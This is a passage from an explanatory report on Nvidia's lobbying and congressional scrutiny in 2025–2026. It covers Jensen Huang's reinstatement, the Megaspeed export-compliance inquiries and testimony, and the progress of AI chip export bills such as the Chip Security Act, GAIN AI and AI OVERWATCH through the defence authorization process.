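Huang's access to the president became an issue in its own right in November 2026, when Huang resigned. Trump publicly called for his return, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, after 11 days. Huang is now chief executive, president and a director. Trump told CNBC, "I believe my intervention was very important" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). He also said that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, and that Nvidia should continue its internal investigation of its export compliance (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

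The inquiries centre on Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that investigators suspect of routing Nvidia chips to China. Huang had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Congress wants to know whether the relationship affected Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed and the government.

The chairmen and senior Democrats of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House committee on China interviewed Huang on 1 December and Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, on 2 December. Both men were under oath, and the committees have since released the transcripts. The transcripts conflict on at least one point, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). Teter said he told Huang at once about his own 2025 decision to block sales to Megaspeed, and that Huang accepted it. Huang had testified that he learned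 of the block "quite a bit later".

Most other accounts of the interviews come from summaries by the committee's Republican majority, which chose what to include and wrote the headings. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang named Teter as the person responsible for export compliance, customer checks and dealings with government bodies. He also acknowledged reports of chip smuggling, though he had said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". When the committees asked whether he stood by that remark, he would not answer directly and pointed to Nvidia's "strong" compliance procedures.

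The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026) describes Teter's dealings with the Commerce Department. Around early 2026, Kessler sent Teter the draft security conditions for Nvidia's own H200 sales to China. Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese companies, and combined their edits. At Kessler's request, he then joined a call between US agencies and presented the companies' position. The facts listed include no example of an edit that BIS adopted, so they do not fully support the committee's heading, which states that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions.

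The other dealings concerned the Megaspeed investigation. Teter said he had raised it with Kessler, who directed him to the enforcement officials at BIS. He asked them about the case, and they replied that it would be "highly unusual" to discuss an ongoing investigation. Asked whether Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to the former Megaspeed executive, Teter said one "must consider the possibility".

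The New York Times reported in November that Teter contacted the investigators in August 2025, citing Kessler's permission, and that Commerce's inquiry later stopped. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) notes that most of this account comes from unnamed officials, and that the Justice Department took over the case at its own request. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", and there are no public charges. Teter's interview supports the claim that he contacted the investigators, but not the claim that the contact stopped their work.

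CBS News, also citing unnamed sources, reported that Teter spoke with government officials, including Lutnick, several times a day. The report is the only evidence of how often they spoke, and nobody has confirmed it on the record.

The senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened another inquiry on 12 November, into the administration's dealings with Nvidia (Law360, *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*). Huang testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Justice Department has subpoenaed the company as a witness in its chip-smuggling investigations.

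### Why these contacts barely affect the totals

Nvidia's lobbying report for the first quarter of 2026 lists five lobbyists but not Huang or Teter, although Teter probably handled the H200 conditions that quarter. Teter also oversees the government affairs team, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's 'pitbull' lawyer ran $10 million lobbying campaign* (2026), and Nvidia's policy requires the general counsel's approval before anyone lobbies a government on its behalf.

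Their absence doesn't show that Nvidia broke the law. Huang very likely falls below the 20% threshold for counting as a lobbyist. Teter is a closer case if CBS's sources are right about his daily calls, but many of his known contacts may not count. The LDA exempts contacts with an agency about a law-enforcement investigation it is conducting, which would cover the Megaspeed questions. It also exempts written answers to an official's request for specific information, which might cover the edits to the H200 conditions, but not the call.

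Nvidia uses method C, which further narrows what counts as lobbying. Huang's talks with Trump about chip exports count, and so do Teter's talks with Lutnick. Teter's talks with Kessler probably don't, because Kessler's rank is too low.

Even the contacts that count add only a little pay and travel to Nvidia's total. Huang's base salary is about $1.5 million a year, so a full day of lobbying the president adds about $6,000, excluding his much larger share awards. That is less than a junior lobbyist would add by working on a minor bill for a month, and less than the $10,000 to which Nvidia rounds its total.

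## The chip bills in Congress

Nvidia's lobbying of Congress is easier to follow than its lobbying of the White House, because lobbying disclosures must list the number of any bill lobbied on. None of the four most important bills on AI chips had become law by early December 2026, but two were close to being added to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill.

| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
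|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447/S. 1705) | Require location checks or similar safeguards on exported AI chips | Cleared for the 2027 NDAA |
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers offer chips to American buyers before selling them to China | Left out of the 2026 NDAA |
| AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) | Ban sales of the best chips to China for at least 18 months, and let Congress block other licences | Cleared for the 2027 NDAA |
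| Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683/S. 3519) | Extend export controls to chips that foreign customers use over the internet | Passed by the House; AI OVERWATCH now has language on the same problem |

Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than 50 years, so lawmakers like to attach other measures to it. The House and Senate each write a version, and a small group of leaders then negotiates the final text. They can drop a measure without a public vote, even if one chamber has approved it. A company that opposes the measure therefore needs to persuade only a few people.

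### The Chip Security Act and location checks

Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). According to Legis1, the bill as introduced gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 is looser. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main clause, which would give Commerce up to a year to act, let it choose among several kinds of "chip security mechanism", and require it to apply them only "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman, who has no legal background, assumes that SIA (Nvidia's trade association) and others pressed for the longer deadline. This is plausible, since SIA was opposing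 the bill at the time.

Commerce could send auditors to a data centre to count the chips, or it could rely on a written statement from the company. Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, so a dishonest operator would have time to prepare.

The toughest option is a "ping". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who co-sponsors the bill, described the principle in S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025). A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge that only a chip with the right secret key can answer. The server can also time the reply to limit how far away the chip could be, because signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most about 2,000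 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km and can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can't make a distant chip look closer by adding delay. But a slow reply doesn't show that a chip is far away, because the connection may be slow, and a chip that is offline doesn't reply at all.

Nvidia's public objections have centred on security. In August 2025 it wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. According to Notebookcheck, it called such controls a "gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compared them to the Clipper Chip, a failed 1990s attempt to build government access into hardware.

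This is a good argument against a kill switch, but a weaker one against a location check, which reports where a chip is without disabling it. Still, Nvidia had some reason to treat the two together. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Foster's original plan would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up, and he now intends to introduce a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Even a harmless check could also reduce Nvidia's sales if foreign buyers don't trust it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, citing American proposals to track chips.

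The argument that location checks might not work has held up less well. SIA called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". His account appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

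Other evidence supports Foster. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based checks "technically feasible to develop", and says working prototypes exist on H100 chips. The Decoder's *Lawmakers in the US support mandatory tracking of AI chip exports* notes that Google uses similar systems to track chips. However, it is easier for a company to track chips in its own data centres than in someone else's. Trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" first. The Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it.

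The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill would require $12 million in federal spending from 2026 to 2031, which doesn't include chipmakers' costs. The committee text allows either a software check or a requirement for new hardware. A software check should be cheap for Nvidia, because its chips already transmit data on temperature and power use, while new hardware would cost much more.

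Supporters' best argument is that chips are being smuggled. A week before the committee's vote, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a server maker, with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The case gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

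### The fight over the GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act passed the Senate but did not become law. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the effort to include it in the Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2026. It would have required Nvidia, AMD and other chipmakers to offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them in China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

Supporters argued that AI chips were scarce and that American companies should not have to wait behind Chinese ones. A statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) summed up the duty as "serve American buyers first; verify no domestic backlog or capacity harm". The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft backed the bill publicly and Amazon backed it privately. Both buy Nvidia chips in bulk for their data centres, so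 the bill would have given them priority over Chinese buyers.

Nvidia replied that the bill addressed a nonexistent problem, because the company never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones. This was the main factual dispute. If Nvidia was right, it could have certified that it had no backlog and kept selling, so the duty would have added little more than paperwork. If chips were scarce, the duty would have blocked sales to China, as the bill intended. Nvidia argued more persuasively that the bill would make it a less reliable supplier, since a Chinese customer that could lose its place in line to any American buyer would have more reason to switch to a domestic supplier such as Huawei.

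In autumn 2025, Nvidia went further and portrayed the bill as the work of "AI doomers", people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. This was an odd charge against Banks, who presented his proposal as an "America First" measure, and it angered some Republicans who supported him.

The Senate passed its defence bill with the GAIN provision in October. The House version lacked it, so the provision could survive only if the negotiators agreed to include it. By 3 December they had left it out. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called the omission a "massive lobbying win". Huang told reporters that day that leaving it out was wise, and that the provision would have done more harm than the AI diffusion rule.

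Banks attributed most of this to Nvidia. At the December 2026 hearing, he told Huang that the company had "spent $5 million dollars" and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). But Nvidia must have spent less than that on this bill, because $5 million is roughly what it reported for all its federal lobbying in 2025, including the months before the GAIN fight began.

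Like Nvidia, the White House opposed the provision, which mattered because Trump's party controlled both chambers. The administration had its own reason to object, since a rule that put American buyers first could have delayed the H200 sales to China that Trump approved five days after the omission became public.

The White House's opposition was not independent of Nvidia, since Huang had been pressing Trump for access to the Chinese market all year. His personal lobbying of senators is less likely to have decided the matter. He met Republican senators on 3 December, the same day that Bloomberg reported the omission, so the negotiators had probably already made up their minds. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, remained sceptical of chip sales to China afterwards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*

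Nvidia very probably helped defeat the bill. But it would have been hard to pass even against a weaker lobbying campaign, because the White House opposed it and the House text did not include the provision.

### AI OVERWATCH and remote access

Banks's next measure, the AI OVERWATCH Act, is stricter than GAIN, which would have allowed sales to China once American buyers had been served. AI OVERWATCH would ban sales of chips as powerful as Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. For other advanced chips, Congress would have 30 days to block a licence. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, leads the House bill.

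The case against a ban is that it would close a huge market to Nvidia and help its competitors. Huang valued the Chinese opportunity at $50 billion in August 2025, and Fortune (2025) noted that Chinese chipmakers were catching up. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they will fund the development of chips that may later compete with Nvidia's outside China.

Nvidia's results weaken the first half of this case. In the quarter it had just reported, revenue rose 56% to $46.7 billion even though it shipped no H20s to customers in China. The second half is harder to dismiss, because Chinese rivals need years to catch up and one good quarter can't show whether they will. But Beijing was also discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips, so looser American rules would not necessarily have won the market back.

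Mast said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that if the United States is going to export advanced AI chips, it needs confidence that the Chinese military won't get them. He pointed to the use of AI chips on the battlefields of Iran, Russia and Ukraine. A location check can't settle this concern, because a chip sold legally to a Chinese company could still be used for military work, which only a limit on the sale itself would prevent.

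A ban would cost Nvidia little at first. The government already bars Blackwell sales to China, and Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s there, though it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter. The bill's larger effect would be to shift power from the president to Congress. The president can now open the Chinese market to a new chip, as Trump did with the H200. Under the bill, he could not allow Blackwell sales without a change in the law, and Congress could block other licences.

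The Remote Access Security Act addresses Chinese companies' rental of chips in foreign data centres, a workaround BIS cited when it issued the diffusion rule. The bill would extend the export-control statute to certain forms of remote access, allowing the government to require licences for them. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (also reported in Briefly's *Congress votes to close China cloud chip export loophole*). The AI OVERWATCH text prepared for the defence bill includes remote-access language backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican. The BIS rule of November 2026 already partly overlaps with the bill, but a later administration could withdraw a rule more easily than it could repeal a law.

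### When the bills appear in Nvidia's filings

| Quarter | Bills named in Nvidia's own report |
|---|---|
| July–September 2025 (probable date) | Chip Security Act; 2026 NDAA |
| October–December 2025 | Chip Security Act; 2026 NDAA, "including S.A. 3505" |
| January–March 2026 | Chip Security Act; AI OVERWATCH Act; Remote Access Security Act; 2027 NDAA |
| April–June 2026 | Same as the previous quarter |

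The first row relies on an inference about which quarter a lobbying report covers. Legis1 describes an undated Nvidia report that names the Chip Security Act, and says it was the first to list Flynn Rico-Johnson, who left the government in June 2025. Legis1's spending figures for Nvidia end with the third quarter of that year, so the report most likely covers July to September. Nvidia could have named the bill in its report for the previous quarter, since lawmakers introduced it in May.

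Nvidia's lobbying report for the first quarter of 2026 is the first to mention the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act. Mast had introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act only in December. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act dates from spring 2025, but Nvidia's report for the fourth quarter of 2025, as reproduced by Quiver Quantitative, does not mention it. The House passed that bill in the first quarter of 2026.

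The GAIN AI Act does not appear by name in any of these reports, although it was the subject of Nvidia's most public campaign. Any lobbying on it would fall under the 2026 NDAA, so a search of the filings for "GAIN" would miss it. The entry for Senate amendment 3505 may refer to the act, but Nvidia gave only the number. An outside firm's $80,000 report for the third quarter of 2025 is even less specific, listing the NDAA for "issues related to artificial intelligence".

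A lobbying filing that names a bill does not show the company's position on it or how much the company spent on it, so a company could reverse its position entirely and file the same description each quarter. Nvidia's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter describes its work on the chip bills in exactly the same words as the first-quarter report. Yet during 2026 Nvidia's trade association opposed the Chip Security Act while, according to Foster, Nvidia's own staff told him that they could comply with it. By December Banks was asking Huang how Nvidia could now be "for" a bill it had fought. Huang said he did not recall the comment.

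### The defence bill for 2027

A year after GAIN failed, chip measures were doing much better. In July 2026, Banks got AI OVERWATCH into the Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Lawmakers also sought to include the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Beijing denounced the plan, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Nvidia's reports for the first half of 2026 do not name the MATCH Act, which would affect its suppliers more directly than Nvidia.

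In November, lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent had made the three measures more likely to pass (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). The scandal can't fully explain the measures' prospects, because AI OVERWATCH was in the Senate bill months before the news broke, but it made Nvidia's objections harder for politicians to defend.

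Nvidia also changed its approach, announcing wider export-control and national-security programmes on 30 November, three days before Huang's Senate hearing (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Companies outside the United States that rent out AI computing power will have to install Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia software that can track processors for US government audits. This is close to what the Chip Security Act would require. It could also help Nvidia if the bill passes, since Commerce would choose the tracking method and might accept one that Nvidia already uses.

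Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three in the defense bill, and Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also supports them. As of 4 December, the negotiators had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass the bill before it could go to Trump.
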